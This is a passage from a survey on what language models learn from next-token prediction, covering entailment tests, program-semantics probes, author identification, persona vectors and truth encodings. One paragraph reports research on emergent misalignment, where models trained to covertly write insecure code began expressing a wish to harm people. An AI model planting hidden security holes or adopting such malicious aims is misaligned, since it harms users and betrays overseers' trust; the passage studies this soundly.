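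Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) set out to show in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* that entailment can be calculated from the probabilities of texts. In their model, the latent variable is a speaker's belief *w* about the state of the world, and the meaning of a sentence is the set of states in which it is true. A corpus mixes texts by many speakers with different beliefs.

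They start with a simple speaker, who picks sentences at random from those that are true according to *w*. If x entails y, then y is true whenever x is, so after saying x this speaker is exactly as likely to say y as to repeat x. If x does not entail y, some speakers who say x believe that y is false. These speakers might repeat x but would never say y, so x followed by y is rarer across the corpus than x followed by x.

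The main theorem concerns a more realistic speaker, named *Gricean* after the philosopher Paul Grice, who wants to be informative and brief. After saying x, this speaker says y with a probability proportional to

exp(α × information − cost)

The information is the increase in the logarithm of the probability that a listener gives to *w* on hearing y after x. The cost could be the length of y, and α determines how strongly the speaker favours informative sentences. The test for entailment is then

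score = log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$)

where $ marks the end of the text. The first two terms compare how often speakers continue x with y and how often they stop after x. This depends on both the information in y and its cost. The last two terms make the same comparison for a speaker who has just said y. Repeating y conveys no information, so this comparison depends only on the cost. Subtracting it leaves the information that y adds to x. If x entails y, there is none and the score is zero.

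For example, suppose half of the people with two cats have an orange one, and the listener knows this. Hearing "One is orange" then doubles the listener's probability for the true situation. With α = 2, this multiplies the sentence's weight by 2² = 4. Let stopping have a weight of 1, and let the effort of saying any sentence divide its weight by 4. Speakers without an orange cat can say "Neither is orange", which is equally informative.

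| Continuation of "I have two cats" | Weight if one is orange | Weight if neither is | Average weight | Average compared with a repetition (1/4) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I have a cat" | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| "One is orange" | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.69 |
| "I don't have a cat" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −∞ |

The entailed sentence scores zero, the informative one scores above zero, and the contradiction scores below any finite number.

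According to the theorem, only entailed sentences score zero, but Merrill, Wu and colleagues mention a later correction. The score can also be zero if y nearly contradicts x, so that few speakers can truthfully say both. Other sentences seem to be exceptions too. In the example, "One is orange" would also score zero if α were 1. Only half the speakers could truthfully say it, but they would be exactly twice as likely to say it as an uninformative sentence of the same cost, so the effects would cancel out.

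### From ideal probabilities to real ones

The test requires the true probabilities of texts, which nobody has. One could estimate them by counting how often each text occurs in a corpus. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen calculated that doing this for four-word sentences would take a corpus of about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the size of the training data of the 2020 model GPT-3. Each additional word multiplies the required size by about 21, so ten-word sentences would take a corpus of about 10¹⁷ sentences.

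A language model can generalise to sentences it has never seen, but the test depends on p(yy), the probability that someone says the same thing twice in a row. Such repetition is rare in ordinary text, so a model can estimate its probability badly with almost no effect on the model's loss. The researchers therefore doubted that the language models of the time would give reliable results.

They tested the theorem on an artificial language with three possible states of the world and seven utterances, one for each combination of states that an utterance could leave open. Simulated Gricean speakers produced up to 10 million texts. They estimated the probabilities by counting whole texts and, separately, with a trigram model, which predicts each utterance from the previous two. Entailed pairs scored much closer to zero on average than other pairs. The trigram model separated entailed pairs from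 the others better than counting did, and sentence length affected it less.

They also proved a more general result that does not require speakers to be Gricean. Suppose that whenever two possible systems of meaning differ in which sentences entail which, at least one text has a different probability under each. Then some calculation on the probabilities of texts recovers entailment. The proof does not give this calculation, which may depend on how the speakers behave.

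### The test on real language models

Merrill, Wu and colleagues applied the test to the smallest and largest public models in six families: GPT-2, OPT, Llama-1, Vicuna, Llama-2 and Llama-2-Chat. The models ranged from 117 million to 70 billion parameters. They took sentence pairs from RTE, MNLI, WaNLI and ANLI, four datasets built to measure how well programs recognise entailment. The datasets range from about 2,500 to nearly 400,000 pairs, each labelled for whether one sentence entails the other. Merrill, Wu and colleagues also generated pairs from templates to test particular constructions.

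To avoid choosing a cut-off score, they measured how often a randomly chosen entailed pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-entailed pair. A useless test would give 50 per cent. According to the theory, entailed pairs should score near zero and most other pairs higher, so the result should be below 50 per cent.

On all four collections, it was generally above 50. The scores distinguished entailment better than a baseline that used only sentence length, but in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts. The models gave entailed sentences relatively high probabilities as continuations. Models with a lower loss on ordinary web text separated the pairs better. The separation also improved during the training of Pythia-12b, whose developers released copies from many stages of training, and it rose sharply on three of the collections after about a billion tokens.

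The direction was still reversed when the researchers removed contradictions from the collections, although the link with loss became weaker in some cases. Contradictions could have produced some of the pattern, because the collections count them as pairs without entailment and the theory already predicts that they score lowest. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict entailment from the four log-probabilities alone. It learned roughly the reversed test, with less weight on the last two terms. They suggest that the lower weights compensate for the tendency of transformers to copy earlier text, which would make p(yy) too high.

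### How often people say what they have already implied

If real people behaved like Gricean speakers, they would hardly ever write a sentence that the preceding text entails. To estimate how rarely, Merrill, Wu and colleagues assumed that for every such sentence, another of the same length conveys 10 nats of information (about 14 bits). The entailed sentence should then have a probability of at most e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

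To measure the real frequency, they took runs of six consecutive sentences from books, Wikipedia, news reports, reviews of restaurants and other businesses, and answers on Yahoo. They used two trained classifiers to decide whether the first five sentences entailed the sixth, kept the cases on which both agreed, and removed errors by hand. The share of entailed sentences ranged from 0.24 per cent on Wikipedia to 1.88 per cent in one of the two news collections. These shares are roughly 50 to 400 times the estimated maximum for a Gricean speaker.

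About 44 per cent of these sentences repeated an earlier statement, often for emphasis. One reviewer complained that a beer came with a lemon in it, then stressed that it was a lemon and not an orange. Another 36 per cent were summaries or conclusions. For example, after several sentences about watery, tasteless oysters, a reviewer added that the oysters were disappointing.

The researchers considered two changes to the speaker model that would allow for this. In one, speakers repeat themselves in case the listener missed something. If this explained the reversal, repeating x several times in the test should restore the original direction, but the reversed test worked even better. Most of the improvement also appeared when the researchers inserted blank spaces instead of repetitions, so it probably came from giving the model more tokens to process rather than from a better account of speakers.

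The other change is more promising. An explanation can make its conclusion easier to take in, so the cost of saying y may fall after x. If Δ(x, y) is this reduction in cost, the score becomes

score = information term + Δ(x, y) − Δ(y, y)

where the information term is what the original test was meant to measure. If sentences that entail y also tend to prepare the listener for it, Δ(x, y) can outweigh the information term and reverse the result. To test this, the researchers added irrelevant sentences to x, for instance by putting "James lives in Tokyo" between "Olivia lives in Paris" and "Olivia lives in France". The score fell in all the models with around 70 billion parameters, as the explanation predicts, but results for smaller models were inconsistent. Merrill, Wu and colleagues call this weak evidence.

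### Where the original direction holds

The templates gave mixed results. The reversed test worked better for three constructions:

- passives, such as "Olivia saw Mia" followed by "Mia was seen" or "Olivia was seen";
- sentences with two objects, such as "Liam baked Noah a cake" followed by "Liam baked a cake" or "Liam baked Noah";
- *all* and *some*, as in "All of the crops failed" followed by "Some of the crops failed" or "None of the crops failed".

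The last of these is not evidence against the theory, because "None of the crops failed" is a contradiction and should score lowest anyway.

The original direction worked better for connectives and, in most cases, for numbers. "I saw James" entails "I saw James or Olivia" but not "I saw James and Olivia", and the models gave the entailed sentence the lower score. Merrill, Wu and colleagues suggest that "I saw James" can't prepare a listener for a sentence about Olivia, because it doesn't mention her. The first sentence would then save the listener little effort, and the original test should work. This doesn't explain the results for the number sentences, which introduce nobody new. The original direction also worked better when "At least two of the crops failed" was followed by "At least one of the crops failed" or "At least three of the crops failed".

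Shared wording might also explain part of the reversal. A language model tends to assign higher probability to words that have just appeared, and an entailed sentence often reuses words from the sentence that entails it. Comparing sentence lengths does not control for this. The passives control for it better, because "Mia was seen" and "Olivia was seen" each repeat one name. But the entailed sentence always repeats the more recent name, so a bias toward recent words could still produce the result for the passives.

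### Inference with the wrong model of the speaker

A researcher who trusted the theorem and had no labelled examples would have classified most of these pairs the wrong way round. The probabilities contained information about entailment, but interpreting them required an assumption about how meaning influences what people say, and that assumption was wrong for many kinds of sentence. Merrill, Wu and colleagues could discover this only because people had already judged which pairs were entailments. They needed these labels to tell which end of the scale meant "entailed", just as someone would need labels to attach names to the two groups of documents in the example of Ann and Ben.

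A language model can predict text without solving this problem. It can learn that people add summaries to reviews, and that they seldom say "or Olivia" after naming only James, without combining these habits into a single judgement about entailment. The test uses only a model's probabilities, so it cannot show whether the model represents entailment internally. The link between lower loss and better separation shows that models that predict text better also capture more of the effects of meaning on text, but it does not show that they have recovered the meaning itself.

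### Programs for a robot on a grid

The meaning of a computer program is much easier to define, because it is what the program does when it runs. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) used a small language that controls a robot on an 8 × 8 grid with obstacles and markers. Its five operations move the robot forward, turn it right or left, and put down or pick up a marker. The language has no loops or conditions, so every operation produces exactly one new state.

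They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 operations. Each training text showed five input grids, the five resulting grids, and then the program, but never the states in between. The transformer was trained only to predict the next token and had none of the built-in ability to interpret such examples that Bender and Koller expect a learner to need.

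After training the model, the researchers gave it new sets of grids, and it wrote a correct program for 92.4 per cent of them. Its accuracy stayed at about 10 per cent for the first half of training, and at one point it responded to every task with nine instructions to pick up a marker. Its programs then became more varied, and most of the gain in accuracy came in the last quarter of training.

Jin and Rinard recorded the activations as the transformer wrote its programs, and trained probes to predict three facts about the robot after each operation: its direction, its position relative to where it started, and whether it faced an obstacle. Each probe's score was the geometric mean of its accuracies on the three facts. By the end of training, a linear probe scored 63.2 per cent and a small neural network with two hidden layers scored 82.3 per cent. In the second half of training, the probe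 scores rose closely in line with the share of correct programs (R² of 0.82 to 0.90).

### Separating the model from the probe

These scores alone do not show that the transformer tracks the robot. Its activations might contain just the starting grids and a list of the operations so far, and the probe might have learned to run the program itself. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the operations mean and trained new probes on the same activations to predict the robot's states under the new meanings. If the activations held only the grids and the list, a probe should learn either set of meanings equally well.

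They tried two sets of new meanings. The mirrored set swaps left and right turns, while the scrambled set changes all five operations so that, for example, "move" turns the robot left. The table shows the probes' scores for the current state, in per cent.

| Probe | Original meanings | Mirrored | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
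| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe scored highest with the original meanings, which is evidence that the transformer had done some of the computation needed to run the program. But the drops with other meanings were small compared with the scores. The two-layer probe scored 82.3 per cent with the original meanings and still reached 76.1 per cent with meanings the transformer had never encountered, so this evidence does not let us attribute most of the 82.3 per cent to the transformer.

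The scrambled meanings are also harder to track, because every operation turns or moves the robot, whereas in the original language putting down or picking up a marker changes none of the three facts. Mirrored meanings avoid this problem but can be too easy to recover. A mirrored path is often a reflection of the original one, so a probe can work it out from a representation of the true path.

In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) accept that their earlier controls did not meet the conditions for a strict comparison. Their new control rotates the meanings of three operations: turning right becomes turning left, turning left becomes moving, and moving becomes turning right. A model trained on programs with these meanings would have an equally difficult task, so any advantage for the original meanings must come from what the transformer learned. They also removed the final grids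 from the input, so the transformer could not use them to work out where the robot would end up.

The original meanings still had an advantage with all three kinds of probe. For states after 6 to 10 operations, the two nonlinear probes scored about 48 and 51 per cent, 12 and 15 points higher than with the rotated meanings. For states after fewer than 6 or more than 10 operations, they scored about 52 and 58 per cent, but the advantage was only 4 and 7 points, so the higher scores came with less evidence that the transformer had learned anything. When Jin and Rinard used mirrored meanings as the control in this version, the advantage disappeared.

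### States that the text leaves open

Each program in the training text has 6 to 10 operations, and the text shows the grid only before the first operation and after the last. A learner therefore never sees the result of just one to five operations. Other rules could in principle produce the same final grids through different early states. For instance, one operation could send the robot somewhere else and the next could bring it back. A learner then can't identify the early states from the text unless it favours simpler rules.

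The transformer seems to follow the usual rules. In the 2024 study, probes trained only on states after 6 to 10 operations and tested on the other states also did better with the original meanings than with the rotated ones. In the 2023 study, the two-layer probe found the robot's position 93 per cent of the time after one operation and 75 per cent after five. One would expect this steady decline if the transformer followed the program step by step and its errors built up. The decline is less consistent with recalling final grids from training, although some longer programs contain operations with no effect and so end in the same state as a shorter one.

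Neither study changed the transformer's activations, as researchers did with the Othello and chess models, so it remains unclear whether the transformer uses the robot's state to choose the next operation.

### When familiar symbols change their meaning

Ordinary code also seldom includes the intermediate states of a running program. According to *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025), a Llama model with no special training for the task correctly predicted the complete state after the next line of a program only 10.6 per cent of the time. Models trained on records of running programs did much better. Training on code alone had evidently not made this model good at reporting such states, though the model might still have represented parts of them.

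In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested what large models do when the meaning of a program changes but its symbols do not. They gave eleven models programs in a simplified version of C, together with formal rules for what each symbol does, and asked for the final values of the variables. In one version, the rules swapped familiar meanings, so that + subtracted and − added. In another, the operations kept their usual meanings but had unfamiliar symbols from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from five of the models on 162 short programs adapted from human-written code.

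| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |

Most of the models could match the rules to descriptions in English almost perfectly, so misreading the rules does not explain the failures. They could also apply the rules when the symbols were new, so the main difficulty was overriding what they had already learned about + and −. Gemini 2.5 Pro could do this on short programs, but on randomly generated ones with a median length of about 800 lines, its score fell from 69 to 39 per cent when the meanings were swapped.

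Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that models often rely on associations from their training instead of the rules they are given. The models may still have learned something about what programs do. In nearly all their training code, + means addition, so predictions that strongly favor that meaning reduce the number of bits needed to encode the code. Next-token training rewards learning what a symbol usually does, but gives little practice in treating that meaning as changeable.

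## Authors, their beliefs and the truth: what a model infers about the source of a text

People who write about the same subject often disagree, and some of them are mistaken or lying. A model can therefore predict a text better if it infers what kind of person wrote it, much as the chess networks estimated the strength of the players.

### Text as the work of agents

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, describes authors with the belief-desire-intention model, a general account of how agents act. An agent has beliefs about the state of the world, desires that rank possible future states, and intentions to act in ways that lead to the states it prefers. Some of these intentions are communicative, such as the intention to warn a reader or to praise a product. A collection of texts then comes about in three steps:

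1. An author with beliefs B and desires D comes from a population of possible authors.
2. The author forms a communicative intention I, with probability p(I | B, D).
3. The author writes a text U, with probability p(U | I).

A language model sees only texts, so an author's beliefs (B), desires (D) and intentions (I) are latent variables. Bender and Koller argue that a collection of texts contains no signal about intentions, but Andreas argues that intentions leave traces in text, as grammar does. For example, to plausibly continue a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a model has to predict what else someone with this belief would think, even though the belief is false and rare.

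Andreas claims that current models, in predicting the next word, sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the author, and of other people mentioned in the text. Andreas also claims that these representations then affect what the model writes, as an author's beliefs and aims affect what the author writes. The beliefs represented are those of an author who could have written the text so far, and they change when the text does, so neither claim implies that the model itself believes anything.

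### An encyclopedia by authors who disagree

Andreas tested both claims on an artificial encyclopedia. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each type writes a third of the articles. Each article lists ten propositions its author believes, with nothing to identify the author. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained an LSTM to predict them.

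The network then wrote articles of its own. Of these, 31 per cent were consistent with an A-type author, 33 per cent with a B-type author, and 36 per cent only with an O-type author. The network had learned that most articles are internally consistent, although the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself. A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98 per cent accuracy.

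This is probably about as accurate as any reader could be. Suppose each proposition is one token, and the two sets are equally large and do not overlap. An O-type author then draws the first five propositions from a single set one time in 16, so the article up to that point looks exactly like the work of an A-type or B-type author. The highest possible accuracy is therefore 1 − (1/3 × 1/16), or 97.9 per cent.

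To test the second claim, Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state from A-type articles. The network then produced A-type articles 89 per cent of the time and O-type articles otherwise.

Inferring the author helps the network predict the text. On the same assumptions, knowing that an author is A-type or B-type halves the number of propositions that can come next, which saves one bit per proposition. The average saving across the three types is 6.7 bits per article, while identifying the type takes at most log₂ 3, or 1.6 bits.

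Andreas calls the hidden variable a belief, but the articles would be the same if all the authors agreed about everything and the A-types preferred to write about one group of topics. The network could also do equally well by counting how many propositions have come from each set, as in the example of Ann and Ben. Andreas expects real models to infer authors less cleanly, partly because methods that learn latent variables without labels often settle on the wrong ones, and more than one set of variables may fit the data.

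### The sentiment neuron

Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever had already found a similar variable in natural text in 2017. They trained an LSTM with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. As Andreas recounts, a single unit tracked whether a review was favourable. On film reviews, its activation predicted whether the rating was positive or negative with 92 per cent accuracy. Holding the unit at its highest or lowest value made the network write positive or negative reviews.

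Sentiment is a relatively easy latent variable to find because it affects word choice throughout a review. The unit also tracks only the attitude a review expresses. Praise from a reviewer paid to write it would activate the unit much the same as praise from one who liked the product, so the experiment is better evidence that models infer communicative intentions than that they infer beliefs.

### Naming the author of a single text

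Current models can often identify who wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of candidates or other writing samples. The largest test used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Nobody had published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55.5 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 48.8 per cent, Gemini 4 Argon 37.7 per cent, GPT-6.1 Sol 22.3 per cent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.4 per cent.

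In the example of Ann and Ben, a model could not learn the authors' names from the documents. Much real text comes with a byline or a username, so a model can learn to connect a name with a way of writing and a set of interests. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only the names of people who had written recent short stories and novel excerpts, and asked how well it knew them. It later identified 92 per cent of the texts by writers it had rated as well known, 20 per cent of those by moderately familiar writers, and none of the 91 by unknown ones. The model therefore seems to have learned to connect names with writing.

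The result is therefore strong evidence that models learn about particular writers, but weaker evidence that they infer a stranger's beliefs or aims. Some clues to a text's author are also in its content. Having an AI rewrite a text only partly hid its author, and a reviewer's specialism may rule out many candidates even if the model ignores style. On Reddit, Fable 5.2 named the author of 79 per cent of comments in a C++ programming forum, but only 13 per cent in one about anthropology.

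Models can also infer broader attributes of authors, such as their demographic group, but less reliably. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes this ability as well established, but in its own case study, six leading models misjudged an author's age and were poorly calibrated in their confidence. It also describes a 2025 audit by Wyss and Overdorf of methods for attributing social media posts. The audit found no measurable demographic bias when the true author was among the candidates. When the true author was missing, the methods tended to pick someone from the same demographic group, which suggests that they fall back on group traits when nothing points to an individual.

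Desai and colleagues tested only models that had gone through *post-training*, in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. The link with familiarity suggests that the models learned about authors during next-token pretraining, but later training probably helped them use that knowledge. For Reddit users whom Fable 5.2 rated as only a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8 to 38 per cent when the model reasoned for longer before answering.

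Later training may also suppress a model's ability to identify authors. In the forum post *Claude doesn't know who you are*, a writer reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had often identified them, but Opus 4.8 refused far more often and never guessed correctly. Some readers suspected that Anthropic had trained the model not to name authors, while others thought it was less capable. One commenter found that Opus 4.8 could still identify them from 500 words, at least sometimes. These trials were informal, and nobody has established the cause.

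### Before and after post-training

A better way to separate the two kinds of training is to compare the same model before and after post-training. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) did this for six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, using German texts written by people or by AI. Laubrock trained linear probes to tell the human texts from the AI ones, and also asked the models directly, comparing the probabilities they gave to the answers "human" and "AI". The table shows the percentage of the time that an AI-written text scored as more AI-like than a human one. Chance is 50%. The last three columns are medians across models.

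| Texts | Classifier using word frequencies | Probe on activations | Answers before post-training | Answers after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat messages | 89 | 83 | 44 | 31 |
| Newspaper articles | at least 99 | 97 | 51 | 44 |
| Textbook summaries | at least 99 | over 99 | 56 | 49 |

The activations contained the information, but the models' answers hardly reflected it, even before post-training. Post-training made the answers worse on average in all six model families, though the size and sometimes the direction of the change depended on the wording of the question. Many models reversed the clues in the chat messages, treating long words and nouns as signs of AI, although the AI messages in this collection used more verbs than the human ones.

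The probes are not good evidence that the models had inferred what kind of author was writing. A classifier that only counted words did at least as well, and a probe on the average of the input vectors, which the network had not yet processed, did nearly as well. A probe trained on the newspaper articles also ranked the chat messages the wrong way round, so it had not found a general direction for AI authorship.

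The opposite happened when models had to judge whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", were true. Probes could read the truth almost perfectly from every model, but several base models (those with only pretraining) answered badly, and post-training corrected them. A model can therefore learn more from pretraining than its answers show, and post-training can widen or close the gap between the two.

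*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents, and notes that inferring them can make the speaker's text easier to predict. A *persona vector* is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as a tendency to flatter. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found such directions in the open model OLMo-3 after only 0.22 per cent of its pretraining. Most of them could still steer the model's behaviour after post-training, although post-training changed how the traits were expressed. This is good evidence that next-token prediction produced the directions. Their early appearance also suggests that they may begin as fairly simple features of tone or vocabulary.

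Marks, Lindsey and Olah, researchers at Anthropic, extend Andreas's account to post-training. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), they propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. This would explain *emergent misalignment*, the surprising finding that models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests also began to express a wish to harm people. On this account, the training examples are evidence about the character who wrote them, and someone who secretly plants security holes is more likely to be malicious. When the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the same code was no longer evidence of malice, and the wider change did not occur.

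Interpretability research supports part of this account. One study of emergent misalignment found a feature that controlled the harmful behaviour and was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. But Marks and colleagues point out that features reused from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers may be finding mainly evidence that supports the account. They are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour it explains.

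### The same request in different words

If a model infers what someone wants, it should respond in the same way to different wordings of the same request. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, tested this with 24 estimation tasks in areas such as travel, personal finance and nutrition. Each task had 12 versions with different intents, for instance a tax question with different incomes. They produced ten paraphrases of each task by translating it through a chain of languages and back into English, then asked five models for 25 answers to each prompt. They divided the variation in the answers into three parts:

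- *intent sensitivity*, the share due to differences in what the user wants;
- *articulation sensitivity*, the share due to differences in wording when the intent is the same;
- the remainder, which is variation between answers to an identical prompt.

By their definition, a model that understood intent perfectly would have an articulation sensitivity of zero. None of the models reached zero. Intent explained about 20 per cent of the variation in answers for the two smallest models, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and about 50 per cent for the three larger ones, with 12 to 70 billion. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording. The small models' answers varied so much at random that neither intent nor wording explained much, so their low sensitivity to wording is not a sign of understanding.

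The test measures something narrower than Andreas's communicative intentions. A different income changes the right answer, but the income is in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to infer it. Translation can also change the meaning slightly, although people who checked the paraphrases found that they mostly preserved it.

We would also expect a model that infers authors to be sensitive to wording. Kunievsky and Evans observe that small differences in style often accompany differences in personality, mood or social norms. In pretraining data, a formal question and a careless one probably come from different people and receive different replies, so a good predictor should respond to the difference. An assistant should often ignore it, so the same sensitivity can reduce the loss on ordinary text but count as a failure to understand what a user wants.

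### Why a predictor might keep track of truth

If some authors are more reliable than others, representing whether a text is true may help a model predict it. Andreas cites experiments with TruthfulQA, a set of questions for which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38 per cent of the model's answers were true. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58 per cent, while one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to less than 20 per cent. Neither prompt contained any information about the test questions. The model could evidently give more true answers than it did by default, and the apparent author affected which answers it gave.

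In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show how next-token training could produce this behaviour. They hypothesise that true statements tend to appear near each other, as do false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to later claim that the Earth is flat.

In their artificial language, each example states an attribute for each of two subjects. Both attributes are correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both are random. If there are many possible attributes, the first one shows almost for certain which kind of example it is. Using this information saves the following number of bits on the second attribute:

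−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The saving is one bit if half the examples are true, but only 0.08 bits if 99 per cent are. Small transformers learned to use the truth of the first attribute even when 99 per cent of examples were true. They memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 training batches and at first predicted them in false examples too. After about 7,500 batches, true and false examples became linearly separable in the activations, and the networks lowered the probability of the correct attribute when the first attribute was false.

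Ravfogel and colleagues found similar behaviour in Llama-3-8B, a pretrained model. The model assigned the correct ending of a sentence 4.55 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. When they added the difference between its average activations for true and false statements to its activations, the correct ending became more likely again. This supports Andreas's second claim for a large model, since the prediction depends on a direction that separates true from false.

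Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a collection of news articles, annotators had marked about 2 per cent of events as certainly false, and pairs of such events occurred in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But the annotators judged whether each event happened according to the article, so an accurate article that denies several rumours would count as a cluster of falsehoods.

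"Truth" also has a limited meaning in the artificial language, where the true attribute is the one that appears most often with a subject. If most training examples gave a subject the same wrong attribute, the network would learn to treat that attribute as true.

### Right and wrong answers in equal numbers

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training favours truth even when correct and incorrect answers are equally common. The training text contained 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, and in another they followed a single false rule for each type of problem.

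Krestnikov trained transformers from scratch and measured the correct solution's share of the probability:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + the sum of P(wrong) over every possible wrong solution)

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training text has a share of 50 per cent. The table gives average results in per cent. *Pair accuracy*, a common measure in earlier research, is how often a model assigns a higher probability per token to the correct solution than to one wrong solution.

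| Parameters | Share against all random errors | Share against the one error in the training text | Pair accuracy against that error | Share against one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 65.5 | 71.7 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 80.3 | 89.2 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 77.6 | 87.4 | 48.8 |

At 86 million parameters, the model gives the correct solution 59.0 per cent of the probability against random errors. Comparing the correct solution with a single error makes this preference look three to four times as large. A typical problem has about 12 possible wrong solutions. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong but has not memorised which error goes with which problem. It gives the correct solution 50 per cent and each wrong one about 4 per cent. The correct solution is then 12 times as probable as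 any single wrong one, although its probability only matches how often correct solutions appear in the text.

The smaller models also give some probability to errors that never occur in their training text, so their low shares do not show a preference for falsehood. In a related test, a network with 3.5 million parameters gave about a third of the probability to wrong answers even when trained only on correct ones.

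With one false rule, each problem has only one wrong solution, so no splitting can occur. The networks did not favour the truth at any size. The shares were slightly below 50 per cent because the wrong solutions are a little shorter on average. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the share at 86 million parameters was 49.3 per cent.

Minimising the loss cannot explain the preference for correct solutions over random errors either. The loss on this text is lowest when the model gives the correct solution a probability of exactly 50 per cent, and a probability of 59 per cent raises the loss by about 0.024 bits per problem. If compression favours the truth here, it must do so through |H|, the length of the model's own description. Correct solutions need a shorter description because they follow from a few rules, while random errors have to be stored one by one.

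### Two failed tests of a compression mechanism

Krestnikov designed two experiments to test this explanation. The first varied the number of false rules from one to ten, with a rule chosen at random for each problem. More rules make the errors harder to predict, so the preference for the truth should grow. Pair accuracy rose from 47 per cent with one rule to 79 per cent with two and 90 per cent with ten. But the correct solution's share of the probability, measured against all the possible errors together, did not rise. It was 47.9 per cent with one rule, 47.8 with two and 38.7 with ten. Pair accuracy rose only because the probability of an error was divided among more alternatives.

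The second experiment used a single false rule and varied how long it took to describe. The rule replaced the product of two numbers *a* and *b* with

*ab* + T[|*a*| mod L]

where T is a fixed table of L numbers. A longer table takes more bits to write down, so MDL predicts a stronger preference for the correct answer. For the largest network, the share against the one error in the training text rose from 55.6 to 71.8 per cent as the table grew from 1 entry to 64. Against all the errors that the table could produce, it fell from 55.6 to 51.3 per cent. The network had not fully learned which entry applied to which problem, so it again spread the probability over many errors.

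Krestnikov therefore withdrew an earlier claim that the preference grows with the description length of the false system. Neither experiment provides evidence that compression plays a role, but they do not rule it out.

A third experiment suggests that it matters whether the model can predict the error. Krestnikov kept the set of possible errors the same and changed how the training text chose among them. In a network with 474 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 54.9 per cent when the choice was random and 43.4 per cent when it depended on one visible digit of the problem, a rule the network could learn. The same pattern appeared in networks of up to 3.08 billion parameters. The correct answer still held 65.1 per cent against the particular error that the rule selected, so the lower share does not mean that these networks preferred the false rule. They may just have been less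 confident in the correct answer.

Consistency alone does not determine how well a falsehood competes with the truth. When the table has only one entry, the false rule is completely consistent, yet the correct answer still had a share of 55.6 per cent. This exception is unexplained, but unlike the other false rules, this one changes only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution correct.

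Frequency had a much larger effect. The networks preferred the false solution in 72 per cent of pairs when the false rule supplied 60 per cent of the solutions, and in 90 per cent when it supplied 80 per cent. These comparisons are fair because there is only one possible wrong solution. All these results come from fairly small models trained on formal mathematics, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models.

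### What a consistent falsehood costs

The reduction in bits is easier to see when each author writes more than one answer. Suppose a document contains ten answers by the same author, and that half the authors are always right and the other half always follow the same false rule. A predictor that has learned both rules but ignores authorship needs one bit for every answer, or ten bits per document. One that infers the kind of author from the first answer needs one bit for that answer and none for the rest, whether the author is right or wrong.

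Suppose unreliable authors make random errors instead of following the false rule, and each error is chosen from 12 equally likely possibilities. A document by a reliable author still takes one bit to encode, but one by an unreliable author takes about 37, because earlier errors don't help predict later ones. A predictor therefore gains from modelling who believes what, and a consistent falsehood can take as few bits to encode as the truth.

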